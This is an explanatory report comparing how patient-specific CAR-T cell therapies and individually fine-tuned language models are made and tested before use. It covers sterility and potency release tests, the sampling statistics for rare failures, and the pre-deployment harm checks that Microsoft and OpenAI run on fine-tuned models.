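# Testing patient-specific cell therapies and individually fine-tuned AI models before use

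## How patient-specific cells and individually fine-tuned models are made

An autologous cell therapy is a treatment made from the patient's own cells. The best-known example is CAR-T therapy, used mainly against blood cancers. A laboratory takes the patient's T cells (white blood cells that can kill other cells), inserts a gene that makes them attack the cancer, multiplies them and returns them to the hospital for infusion. Manufacturers make ordinary medicines in large batches, called lots, and one lot supplies many people. Each lot of an autologous therapy is made for a single patient, so it cannot be tested in other people first.

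In artificial intelligence, a company can similarly take a general language model, train it further on its own documents and examples, and obtain a model that no other company has. The developer may have tested the general model at length, but the customised one behaves differently by design. Both fields therefore have to decide how to certify a unit that differs from every unit tested before. How far the answers from cell therapy apply to AI depends partly on which ingredients the units share and which are unique to each. The way they are made determines this.

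### From the patient's blood to the infusion

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates CAR-T cells as gene therapies, and its *Considerations for the Development of Chimeric Antigen Receptor (CAR) T Cell Products* (2024) gives manufacturers recommendations on each step. A chimeric antigen receptor, or CAR, is an artificial protein on the surface of the T cell. Its outer part binds to a chosen molecule on the target cell (the antigen), and its inner part then switches the T cell on.

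Production starts in the clinic with leukapheresis, in which a machine draws the patient's blood, separates out the white cells and returns the rest to the body. Staff label the collected cells, which are the starting material, and ship them under temperature control to the manufacturing site. The cells have to be traceable to the patient from collection to infusion, since a mix-up would give a patient someone else's cells. For autologous products, FDA recommends at least two unique identifiers on the label, a label check before every processing step, and two independent checks of patient and label before the infusion.

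At the plant, technicians select the T cells and activate them, commonly with tiny beads coated to imitate the signals a T cell receives when it meets a threat. Activated cells divide, and they take up new genes more readily. One control FDA gives as an example is a fixed ratio of beads to cells, so that each patient's cells get the same stimulus.

The next step is gene transfer, in which technicians add a vector that carries genetic material into the cells. The vector is often a virus that can no longer reproduce, though some manufacturers instead use electric pulses to open the cells to DNA. Many vectors insert the CAR gene into the cell's own DNA, so all the cell's descendants inherit it. This makes the effect last, but it may also raise the risk of harm that appears late, so FDA recommends long-term follow-up of patients. Too little vector leaves few cells carrying the CAR, and too much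 may give single cells more copies of the gene than the manufacturer's limits allow, so manufacturers keep the amount of vector per cell and the exposure time constant.

The cells then multiply in culture. Meanwhile, staff count them, add fresh medium to keep them at a suitable density, and check how many are alive, which cell types are present and how many display the CAR. Staff use these results to make decisions such as when to harvest.

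After the harvest, the manufacturer puts the cells into the solution for the final product and usually freezes them. Cells can also be given fresh, but they deteriorate quickly, which leaves little time for tests. FDA generally recommends freezing when a central plant supplies distant hospitals, because it allows time for full testing and makes it easier to schedule the patient's treatment. The manufacturer cannot sterilise the product because the cells have to arrive alive, so the whole process has to keep microbes out from the start. While they wait for the cells, some patients need another treatment, called bridging therapy, to hold the disease in check. The hospital thaws the cells under controlled conditions and infuses them.

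Much of this production line is the same for every patient. The manufacturer produces the vector in separate lots and tests each lot for safety, identity, purity and biological activity before using it on any patient's cells. The reagents (the antibodies, growth factors and other materials that act on the cells during production) are also shared, although their quality can vary between suppliers and between lots. The procedure is the same too, and developers can work out much of it using cells from healthy donors. Only the starting cells are specific to the patient, and they vary with the disease and earlier treatment. An allogeneic product removes this difference between recipients as well, because the cells come from a donor and one lot is meant to treat several people.

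### From the customer's data to a working model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a given text. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the result is called a customised model.

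The customer first picks a base model and prepares data, in the simplest case pairs of an input and the output that the model should have given. The training program runs the model on an example, measures how far its predictions are from the desired output, calculates which way to move each trainable weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. It repeats this over the data set, often many thousands of times. The customer and a provider can divide this work, as they do with the fine-tuning service Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that a customer's code can call: one generates text from the model, one calculates the corrections, one applies them to the weights, and one saves the state of training. The customer controls the data and the definition of error, while Thinking Machines Lab runs the hardware.

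The definition of error is usually a short formula. *Small Is Enough* describes a research system, InMyStyle, which trains a model to rewrite machine-edited text in the style of one particular person. As *Small Is Enough* (2026) sets it up, each training pair consists of a machine-style version of a passage, x, and the passage as the user actually wrote it, y. Averaged over the user's tokens, the error is

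L = −(1/|y|) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the user's passage and p is the probability the model gives to the user's token at position t, given the machine version and the user's words up to that point. The error falls as the model finds the user's real wording more probable. Only the user's tokens count. If the sum included the machine-style passage as well, training would push the model towards the very style that it is supposed to replace.

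#### How LoRA keeps the individual part small

A fine-tuning job can change every weight in the model, but then each customer ends up with a complete copy of their own, billions of numbers long. The usual way round this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Consider one layer of the model whose weights form a matrix W, with d_in columns and d_out rows. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

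W′ = W + s·BA

B is a matrix with d_out rows and r columns, A is a matrix with r rows and d_in columns, and s is a fixed scaling number. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. The product BA is the same size as W, so the correction can change every weight in the layer. The form of the correction is limited, however, because A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B computes the full-width correction to the output from those numbers alone.

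A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter is the full set of these corrections for all the layers being adapted. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, report 4.19 million parameters for the private adapter they tested, equal to 64 corrections of the size above. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter file is about 8 megabytes.

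#### Putting the adapter to work

An adapter does nothing without its base model, so the last step is to attach it to that model. Microsoft's October 2026 post *From fine-tuning to shared serving* illustrates this with a preview feature of Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. One deployment holds a base model from the Qwen family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). A customer attaches two named adapters, one for customer support and one for finance. An application requests an adapter by name, and the service applies it. The customer can replace or delete one adapter without affecting the other, although both use the same hardware. Before accepting an adapter, the service checks that the base model has the right name and version.

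### Matching parts

| Part of the line | Autologous CAR-T product | Customised model with a LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | The patient's collected cells | The customer's training data |
| Shared ingredients | Vector, reagents, procedure | Base model, training software, procedure |
| Change made | Insertion of the CAR gene | Addition of BA to selected layers |
| Typical settings | Beads per cell, vector per cell, exposure time | Rank, size of each step, number of passes over the data |
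| Finished unit | One lot for one patient | One adapter, tied to one version of the base model |
| Identity control | Two identifiers and repeated label checks | Deployment name and a check of compatibility |
| Delivery | Thawing and infusion | Loading onto the base model and answering requests |

A CAR-T product consists mostly of the patient's own cells, with the shared CAR gene as a small addition, whereas a customised model is mostly shared, with a small addition from the customer. An adapter of 4.19 million parameters, for example, would be about 1/1,900 the size of a base model with 8 billion. At first glance, this should make models easier to test, because a tester can study the shared base model once for everybody.

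The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, though. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, began with fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things. The company then continued the training of a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens, much of it legal, regulatory and news text, before fine-tuning it in several stages.

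### Three ways to adapt a model

People use "personalised" and "customised" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what a tester would have to examine.

A provider can train separate weights for each customer, typically a company or one of its departments. In Microsoft's example, everyone who uses the finance adapter gets the same weights, which may be trained on data from many employees.

A service can also train weights for each user. InMyStyle keeps the base model frozen and trains and stores a separate adapter for each person. A service with a million users would then run a million different models, each fine-tuned on one person's writing.

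The service can also personalize replies without changing the weights. It stores instructions, a written profile or past conversations, and places the relevant parts in front of the model along with the user's new message. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval and textual profiles of this sort among the existing methods, together with steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers. Two users may get very different replies from the same weights because their inputs differ or, with steering, because the service makes a temporary adjustment. Neither approach produces a new model. An operator can also read a stored profile, which is hardly possible with four million numbers in an adapter.

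### What companies sell in late 2026

Models fine-tuned for individual customers are an established product, but the market is moving from closed models to open-weight ones. OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until their base models retire. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on January 14, 2027, along with the models fine-tuned from them.

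Microsoft, by contrast, has extended its support for fine-tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, posted in February 2026 by an employee using the name davevoutila (2026), announced that current customers could keep training those two models on Foundry. By May Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of four open-weight models, from Ministral-3B up to Llama-3.3-70B. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes another service, in public preview since November, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service divides the work in much the same way. It launched with 14 models and has since added more than 20, which now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service that turns open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi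 into custom models that the customer owns.

Reliable figures on the scale of fine-tuning are scarce. According to the February announcement, "hundreds of customers" have processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models, which suggests heavy use by a fairly small group. In *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen*, the advisory firm Forrester names Thomson Reuters, the legal AI company Harvey and the insurer Travelers among the firms with their own models. Forrester is enthusiastic about the prospects but still calls the pace of new models "a relative trickle across most enterprises". Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models, the starting point for most fine-tuning, were far from the norm in companies, although many were experimenting with them.

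The cost of training a model varies widely. Microsoft lists training from $1.70 per million input tokens, so a single pass over a data set of ten million tokens could cost $17. Lorica reports that the final training run at Thomson Reuters used less than $450,000 of computing, but the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure. The resulting model handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, and commercial and smaller models handle the rest.

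Training separate model weights for each user remains mostly a research subject. At least one company, Personal AI, does it commercially, building a messaging application around a model trained on each person's own texts and notes. *How Personal AI Utilizes W&B to Empower Individuals With Personal Language Models*, an undated customer story from the machine-learning tools maker Weights & Biases, presents training and storing "millions of language models" as the problem the company had to solve. That figure is an ambition and does not establish how many such models exist. As far as outsiders can tell, the memory features of the big consumer chatbots work through stored text rather than per-user weights.

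The reasons go beyond storage. At 8 megabytes each, adapters for a billion users would fill about 8 petabytes, which a large cloud company could manage. The provider would also have to run a training job for each person, repeat it whenever the base model changed, and load the right adapter onto whichever machine received a request. Sui and colleagues consider private adapters hard to scale, and propose shared components with only eight trained numbers per user. Lack of data is another obstacle. A company may have millions of documents, but many users leave only a handful of relevant conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that training on so little tends to overfit, so the adapter picks up accidental features of those few examples along with the person's actual preferences.

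## What "cannot be tested before use" means

Most autologous products can be tested before the patient receives them, although people sometimes say that a therapy made for one patient cannot be. The manufacturer of a CAR-T product runs a list of laboratory tests on every lot and normally releases the lot only if all the results are within set limits.

The tests do leave gaps, though, for four different reasons:

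- Time: some results take longer to arrive than the cells stay usable.
- Material: most tests use up cells, and the patient needs the cells.
- Inference: no other patient can try the lot first, so nobody knows what it does in a human body.
- Rarity: a small sample will usually miss a rare defect.

Each reason calls for a different remedy, and only some of them apply to a customised AI model.

### Results that arrive after the treatment

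The time limit is clearest in the sterility test. In the standard method, a laboratory puts some of the product into two kinds of nutrient broth, keeps them warm for 14 days and looks for visible growth of bacteria or fungi. Testing earlier in production could miss microbes that get in during the last steps. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a draft that FDA finalized with minor changes in August 2026, therefore recommends testing the finished product in its labelled container.

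Frozen cells can be stored until the test result is ready, although a patient with a fast-growing cancer may not be able to wait two weeks. Other products cannot be kept that long. In an older guidance document on sterility tests, FDA notes that many cell products lose viability and potency when frozen or stored.

Patients often receive fresh products before all the test results are in. Provenge, for example, is a treatment for advanced prostate cancer made from the patient's own immune cells. According to its prescribing information, Dendreon's *PROVENGE (sipuleucel-T)* (2025), the company releases each dose based on a Gram stain (a quick microscope check for bacteria), an endotoxin measurement (endotoxin is a toxin from the outer wall of certain bacteria) and a two-day culture. The final culture takes seven days, so its result comes after the infusion. If that result is positive, Dendreon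 informs the physician, tries to identify the microbe and tests which antibiotics work against it.

*Regulation of immunotherapeutic products for cancer and FDA's role in product development*, a paper by FDA staff (Vatsan, Bross and colleagues, 2013), recommends taking an extra sample for culture 48 to 72 hours before the harvest. At release, the laboratory reads this early culture and does a Gram stain on the finished product. The early culture and a culture of the finished product then continue for the full 14 days. If either turns positive, the manufacturer needs a written plan for telling the patient and the physician, extra monitoring, finding the source, and reporting to FDA within 15 days.

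A column in Outsourced Pharma (2026) describes release before the 14-day result as "part of the operating reality" for many autologous products with very short shelf lives. Short shelf life causes the same problem for some products made from donor cells, such as Apligraf, a living skin substitute. Apligraf ships after a 48-hour culture, and according to FDA's *APLIGRAF (GRAFTSKIN)*, the 14-day result is not available when the doctor applies it.

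### Three problem lots in one small trial

*Safety and efficacy of treating symptomatic, partial-thickness rotator cuff tears* (Hurd, Facile and colleagues, 2020) compared an injection of the patient's own fat-derived cells with a steroid injection in people with torn shoulder tendons. At the clinic, a doctor removed 50 mL of fat by liposuction, staff separated out the cells with an enzyme and a centrifuge, and the patient received them within two hours of the liposuction. The release criteria covered the number of cells, the share still alive, endotoxin and a Gram stain.

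The main analysis included 11 patients who had received cells. All 11 Gram stains were negative, but one of the 14-day cultures grew *Propionibacterium acnes*, a bacterium that lives on human skin. Someone had miscalculated the endotoxin in another patient's product at release. The correct figure was 60.5 units, and the limit was 2.5. The investigators discovered the mistake only after the patient had completed a year of follow-up examinations. They excluded a twelfth patient immediately after treatment because the product had failed the release criteria.

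Hurd and colleagues attributed no severe harm to the cells. The patient with the high endotoxin had two heart attacks, about three and four months after the injection, which the investigators classed as unrelated. The trial's endotoxin limit was also strict. Vatsan and colleagues cite a general ceiling for injected drugs of 5 units per kilogram of body weight per hour, which would allow more than 250 units even for the lightest of the 11 patients. Still, a trial this small could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in twenty.

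Of the three problems, only the positive culture is clearly due to the time limit. The clinic had an endotoxin result before the injection, but it was wrong. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the calculation.

### Faster tests and false alarms

A faster sterility test would narrow the gap. In *Evaluation of an automated blood culture detection system for sterility testing*, Snyder, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) added small numbers of six kinds of microbe to two solutions used for cell products and to plain saline, then placed the samples in an incubator that checks for growth continuously. The machine detected growth in all 18 sets of bottles within 72 hours, and the team saw no need to incubate for longer than seven days.

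They also checked their hospital's records since 2016 and found that 36 of 1,667 sterility tests on cell and gene therapy products (2.2 per cent) were positive. At that rate, of every 1,000 fresh products given before the results were in, about 22 would turn out to have tested positive. In 21 of the 36 positive tests, the laboratory found the same skin bacterium as in the shoulder trial (now called *Cutibacterium acnes*). It grows slowly and was not among the six microbes in the experiment, so the evidence for a shorter test is weakest for the contaminant that the hospital found most often.

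Testing quickly can also deprive a patient of the product. Zevaskyn treats an inherited blistering disease with sheets of the patient's own skin cells, corrected with a working collagen gene. FDA turned it down in April 2024, partly because the plan for ensuring that the final product was sterile was inadequate, and later required a rapid sterility test for release. In 2025 this test gave a false positive on the lot for the first commercial patient. Abeona Therapeutics (2025), the manufacturer, could not release the lot, and stopped collecting skin from patients until November while it improved the test. According to the investor news site MarketBeat, the sheets last 84 hours, which leaves little time to resolve a doubtful result. A pharmacy could have replaced an ordinary medicine from another lot.

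Model weights do not spoil, so a provider can hold back an adapter for as long as the tests take. The provider can also shorten the wait by running test prompts on more machines at once, whereas extra incubators do not make bacteria grow faster. Time becomes a problem again if a service retrains each user's adapter every night, which leaves less than a day for tests, or if a failure develops only over weeks of use.

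### Tests that use up the dose

Most tests on cells destroy them. In the shoulder trial, the protocol required at least 5 million cells per dose, and the smallest of the 11 doses contained 8.6 million. If the clinic had taken half of that dose for further tests, the remaining 4.3 million cells would have been too few to use.

The shortage of material can also make it impossible to test the product after a patient falls ill, because the manufacturer may have kept none of it. FDA normally requires manufacturers of biological products to keep material from every lot until six months after the expiry date. FDA's *Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Flexibilities for Developing Human Cellular and Gene Therapy* (2026) acknowledges that this may not be feasible for very small lots or lots made for one patient, and allows for exceptions. FDA is also open to new test methods that need less material.

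This limit does not apply to models. A tester can copy an 8-megabyte adapter in a moment and run any number of prompts through the copy without changing the customer's version. The provider can also keep every version it has released and, after an incident, examine the one that caused it.

### No one else can try it first

When a patient takes a tablet from a new lot, thousands of people may already have taken tablets from earlier lots, and chemical tests can show that the new tablets are practically the same. Clinical trials of a CAR-T product provide weaker evidence about a new lot, because they show how often patients did well on other lots from the same process, each made up of different cells.

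A patient's earlier treatment is only a rough guide to the next dose. A course of Provenge consists of three doses about two weeks apart, each made from a new collection of cells taken about three days before the infusion. The first dose can show how the patient reacts to this kind of treatment, but not whether something went wrong in making the second. Freezing does not solve this problem, because even a frozen lot that has passed every test first enters a human body when the hospital infuses it.

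The tester of a customised model can run the exact model that the customer will use, but cannot be sure what the customer will do with it. An insurer might fine-tune a model to summarise claims, and a year later its staff might connect it to the payment system or ask it for legal advice. Test prompts are a guess about future requests, and a good score on them is evidence about other requests only to the extent that those requests resemble the test prompts.

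Privacy makes the guess harder. A provider that hosts a customer's adapter can test it with a standard set of harmful requests without reading the training data. But the faults most specific to that model are likely to involve the data. For example, the model might repeat one client's confidential details to another. To look for such faults, a tester needs to know what the data contained, and a hospital or law firm may be unable to share it. If the customer has downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on its own machines, the original developer cannot test the result.

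### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n prompts independently from the same kinds of request. The chance that the model passes all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 64 per cent chance of getting through 440 prompts without a single failure. A clean result therefore cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can put an upper bound on it. The usual 95 per cent bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

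(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 440 prompts, the bound is 0.68 per cent. At a failure rate just below that, a model that answers 1,000 requests a day would fail six or seven times a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If every customised model has to meet this standard on its own results, testing 100,000 models takes about 3 billion prompts.

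The table gives the numbers for several failure rates. The costs are illustrative and based on 1,000 tokens for each prompt and its answer, with computing priced at $1 per million tokens.

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts per model, with no failures | Computing cost per model | Prompts for 100,000 models | Computing cost for 100,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $0.30 | 30 million | $30,000 |
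| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3 | 300 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30 | 3 billion | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $3,000 | 300 billion | $300 million |

Judging the answers may be harder than generating them, which costs less than the number of prompts might suggest. Nobody can read 3 billion answers, so a program has to mark them, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, each model produces about 30 false alarms in 30,000 prompts, and 100,000 models produce 3 million. Checking these at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Without these checks, good models would fail the test, much as a good lot of Zevaskyn did.

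The bound holds only if the prompts are independent, and many test sets contain the same request in several wordings. If 440 prompts were really 110 requests in four versions each, and the model always treated the four versions alike, the bound would rise to 2.7 per cent. The bound also does not cover a user who deliberately searches for prompts that make the model fail. When many models are tested, some bad ones will pass by luck. If 100,000 models all had a failure rate of 0.68 per cent, about 5,000 would get through 440 prompts without a failure.

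The same arithmetic applies to cells, where the sample also comes out of the dose. A bag of Provenge holds 250 mL. If 100 bacteria were spread evenly through it and the laboratory took 2.5 mL, the sample would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If one cell in a million carried a dangerous change, a dose of 50 million cells, the minimum for Provenge, would contain about 50 such cells. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one, the laboratory would have to examine 3 million cells, or 6 per cent of the dose.

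### The argument from cell therapy to AI

These limits are the basis for an argument by analogy, which goes as follows:

1. Each unit, whether a patient's lot or a customer's model, differs from every unit that anyone has tested before.
2. Tests on the unit itself can establish only part of what people need to know about it.
3. Much of the assurance therefore has to come from elsewhere, for instance from checks on the starting material, evidence about the process, limits on how much units can differ, or follow-up after release.

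This is a fair description of what cell therapy manufacturers and regulators do. Whether it holds for AI depends mainly on the second step, because a model can differ from all others and still be easy to test.

If a machine could make unlimited exact copies of a finished cell product for free, the laboratory would no longer be short of material. Rare defects would be much easier to find, because the laboratory could culture whole bags and examine billions of cells. The time limit would remain, since the copies would age as fast as the original, and a 14-day culture would still take longer than an 84-hour product lasts.

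The copies would not help much with the problem of inference either. Doctors could give them to volunteers, but a volunteer's immune system would probably attack the foreign cells, or the cells might attack the volunteer. The volunteer also would not have the patient's cancer or treatment history, so the results would not show what the lot will do in this patient.

A customised model is already a product that people can copy for almost nothing, and it does not age. The provider cannot copy the customer's future use, which corresponds to the patient in cell therapy, but can approximate it more closely than medicine can approximate a patient. A company that has been using an earlier model can replay last month's requests to the new one and compare the answers before anyone relies on them. Doing this on its own machines keeps the requests private. The replay will not contain kinds of request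 that have never come up, and a new user with five conversations has hardly anything to replay.

The argument is therefore weaker for models than for cells. A CAR-T lot cannot be tried in a second copy of the patient at any price, whereas a company can pay for a good deal of direct testing of its own model. Thomson Reuters spent roughly $40 million on its training effort, and even the $3,000 test in the table would add very little to that. The argument is much stronger for a service that trains a separate adapter for each user. With a million users, the $30 test would cost $30 million in computing, and the service would have to repeat it after each round of training. The testing could easily cost more than the training.

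## Testing the finished product before release

Despite these limits, the finished product usually has to pass tests before anyone may use it. The manufacturer lists the tests in advance, with an acceptance limit for each, in a specification. For CAR-T cells, FDA expects the tests to establish identity, quality, purity and strength (potency).

Fine-tuned AI models can also be tested before release. Microsoft and OpenAI both run automatic checks on a fine-tuned model before a customer can use it. In both fields, a test can wrongly pass a bad product or fail a good one.

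### What a CAR-T lot has to pass

Two hospital programmes have published their release limits. *Locally manufactured point-of-care CD19 chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy* (Chan, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports on six children with leukaemia in Hong Kong who received cells made in the city. *Navigating CAR-T translation in Australia* (Tan, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) describes preparations for a trial in children with bone cancer.

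| Property | Chan and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: cells that display the CAR | Tested, no figure given | More than 10% |
| Purity: unwanted cells | B cells counted, no figure given | Less than 2% B cells and monocytes |
| Viability: cells still alive | At least 70% | More than 50% after thawing |
| Gene copies | At most 5 per genome | Fewer than 5 per cell |
| Potency | At least 30% of target cells killed | Not a release test at this stage |
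| Bacteria and fungi | None | None |
| Mycoplasma | None | None |
| Endotoxin | Less than 5 units per kg of body weight | Less than 5 units per mL of product |
| Virus able to replicate | None | Tested in the shared vector |

To check the cells' identity and purity, the laboratory adds fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins on the cell surface. A flow cytometer then sends the cells past a laser and counts how many carry each label. If the patient has B-cell leukaemia, leftover B cells are a concern because some may be cancerous.

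In *Harmonisation of quality control tests for academic production of CAR-T cells*, Marton, Clémenceau and colleagues (2025) explain that too many gene copies raise the risk that the vector lands where it switches on a cancer gene or disables a gene that suppresses cancer. The limit on copies guards against this, but cells with too few may display too little CAR to work. The test result is usually an average, so two copies could mean that every cell has two, or that half the cells have none and the other half have four.

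To test potency, the Hong Kong laboratory mixes the product with cells that carry the target, using five CAR-T cells for each target cell, and measures how many target cells die. Manufacturers of approved products instead measure interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that T cells release when they recognise their target. Either test shows whether the cells function in the laboratory, but not whether they will help the patient.

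Mycoplasmas are tiny bacteria that ordinary sterility tests can miss. According to Marton and colleagues, the reference test takes 28 days and about 15 mL of product. The median bag in Hong Kong held 29 mL and the smallest 15.8 mL, so the test would have used about half of a typical bag and nearly all of the smallest. Laboratories can instead use DNA tests, which give a result within five hours.

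The two endotoxin limits are not equivalent, although they look alike. The Australian limit would allow almost 150 units in a 30 mL dose, while the Hong Kong limit would allow fewer than 100 for a child weighing 20 kg. Marton and colleagues recommend converting the result to units per kilogram, since the safe amount depends on the patient's weight.

### Where the limits come from

Tan and colleagues set their safety limits conservatively, following what regulators expect. For properties such as the share of CAR-positive cells, they made test runs with cells from several healthy donors and set the limit at the low end of what the process consistently achieved. The 10 per cent minimum for CAR-positive cells is therefore not a known point below which the treatment stops working. A lymphoma trial described in *CD28-costimulated CD19 CAR-T cells for pediatric mature non-Hodgkin B-cell lymphoma*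 required at least 15 per cent.

For a commercial product, FDA wants limits based on lots that proved safe and effective in clinical trials. FDA's *Flexible Requirements for Cell and Gene Therapies to Advance Innovation* (2026) allows more permissive limits during trials and lets manufacturers ask to revise them after approval if they can show consistent quality.

All six Hong Kong products passed easily. About 96 per cent of the T cells were alive, against a minimum of 70, and the average number of gene copies ranged from 1.7 to 2.5, against a maximum of five. These results are reassuring about the six products, but they are little evidence of how well the tests detect a bad lot, because none of the six was bad.

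Most laboratories run much the same basic tests. In *European survey on CAR T-Cell analytical methods from apheresis to post-infusion immunomonitoring*, at least 15 of the 18 respondents who made or released CAR T cells tested viability, sterility, cell count, endotoxin, mycoplasma and CAR expression. Only three examined in depth which types of T cell the product contained and how exhausted they were.

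### When the test is wrong

Biological tests are imprecise, especially potency tests. The target cells in a potency test are themselves alive, and they vary over time and between laboratories. In *A versatile and GMP-compliant bead-based IFN-γ potency assay*, Dennebos, González-Corrales and colleagues (2026) replaced the target cells with beads that carry a fixed amount of the target protein. They incubated 50,000 cells from the product with 500,000 beads for 24 hours, measured the interferon-gamma the cells released, and subtracted the amount released by cells incubated with bare beads.

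Even for this standardised test, the team's criteria allowed repeat measurements to have a standard deviation of up to 20 per cent of the mean. If a test varies by that much and its errors follow a bell curve, a lot whose true potency is 10 per cent above the minimum would fail about one time in three, and a lot 10 per cent below it would pass nearly three times in ten.

Safety tests can also give false positives and false negatives. Marton and colleagues warn that some mycoplasma kits also react to DNA from other bacteria, and that material in the cell product can prevent the test from detecting endotoxin.

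A trial of drug-loaded red blood cells shows how a test can flag a product as contaminated when it may be clean. *Long-term safety of dexamethasone sodium phosphate encapsulated in autologous erythrocytes* (Koenig, Leuzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 68 patients with ataxia telangiectasia, an inherited disease that damages movement and the immune system. Once a month, staff drew 50 mL of the patient's blood, loaded the red cells with a steroid and returned them. The process took about an hour and a half. Staff took a sample for culture at the end and reinfused the cells immediately, so the result could not affect the decision to use them.

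For 23 patients (34 per cent), at least one culture was positive. The investigators attributed these results to poor handling of the samples. The bacteria were types that live on skin, and none of the patients who received these products developed symptoms of infection or a positive blood culture. These findings are consistent with poor handling but do not prove it, since a few skin bacteria in the product itself might also have caused no visible harm.

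The 34 per cent is the share of patients who had at least one positive culture. Patients had an average of 39 treatments each, or about 2,600 in total, so if each of the 23 patients with a positive culture had only one, fewer than 1 per cent of the products tested positive. Still, a patient who needs a product every month has many chances of a false alarm. If the clinics had waited for the culture results, they might have thrown away good cells because someone had contaminated a sample by touching the tube.

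### Automatic checks on fine-tuned models

The closest AI counterpart to a release panel is the pair of checks in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, a program scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories. After training, another program uses simulated conversations to check the finished model for the same four kinds of harm. If the model produces them too often, the customer cannot deploy it.

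Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a training run if the resulting model is blocked. The November 2025 version of the documentation covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but does not mention the open-weight models that Microsoft now also fine-tunes. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, an April 2026 index of Microsoft's documentation, still lists the check, now under the older "classic" version of Foundry.

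OpenAI runs a similar check for customers who can still use its fine-tuning service. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts and the handling of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail. Customers can see which categories the model failed.

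Both checks concentrate on harm, and neither measures anything like potency. A model that refuses every request would pass, although it would be useless. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their use. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of November 30, 2026 for Evals, the company's platform for such tests, and points customers to Promptfoo instead.

Neither company's documentation gives the thresholds as numbers, so a customer cannot tell how much harm a passing model may still produce. Microsoft also keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", which protects customers' privacy but discards information that could reveal a trend. The Hong Kong manufacturer tracks its results from lot to lot, so it could notice viability falling from 96 towards 70 per cent before any lot failed.

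The tests can also change. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a data set that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, users complained that the data check had rejected harmless files without explanation. These complaints are anecdotal and do not show how common the errors are. But they point to a gap in procedure compared with CAR-T manufacturing, where FDA recommends that manufacturers who change a test assess how the change affects the evaluation of the product.

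### One recipe, different results

A model fine-tuned on the same data may pass once and fail when it is retrained and tested later. The test may have changed, but training is also partly random, so the model itself may be different. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this randomness makes in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

The team, from Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, using LoRA. They trained each model separately on two general collections of questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, both cut to 14,624 pairs and free of safety-related questions. Each run made five passes over the data, and the team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. They repeated every run with five seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training,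 such as the order of the examples. This produced 100 checkpoints (2 models × 2 collections × 5 passes × 5 seeds), and a further experiment brought the total to 150.

Each checkpoint received 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test, ten in each of 44 categories. Another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. A model's harmful compliance rate is the share of these requests that it carries out. In an earlier study, the judge agreed well with human markers (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but every score includes its mistakes.

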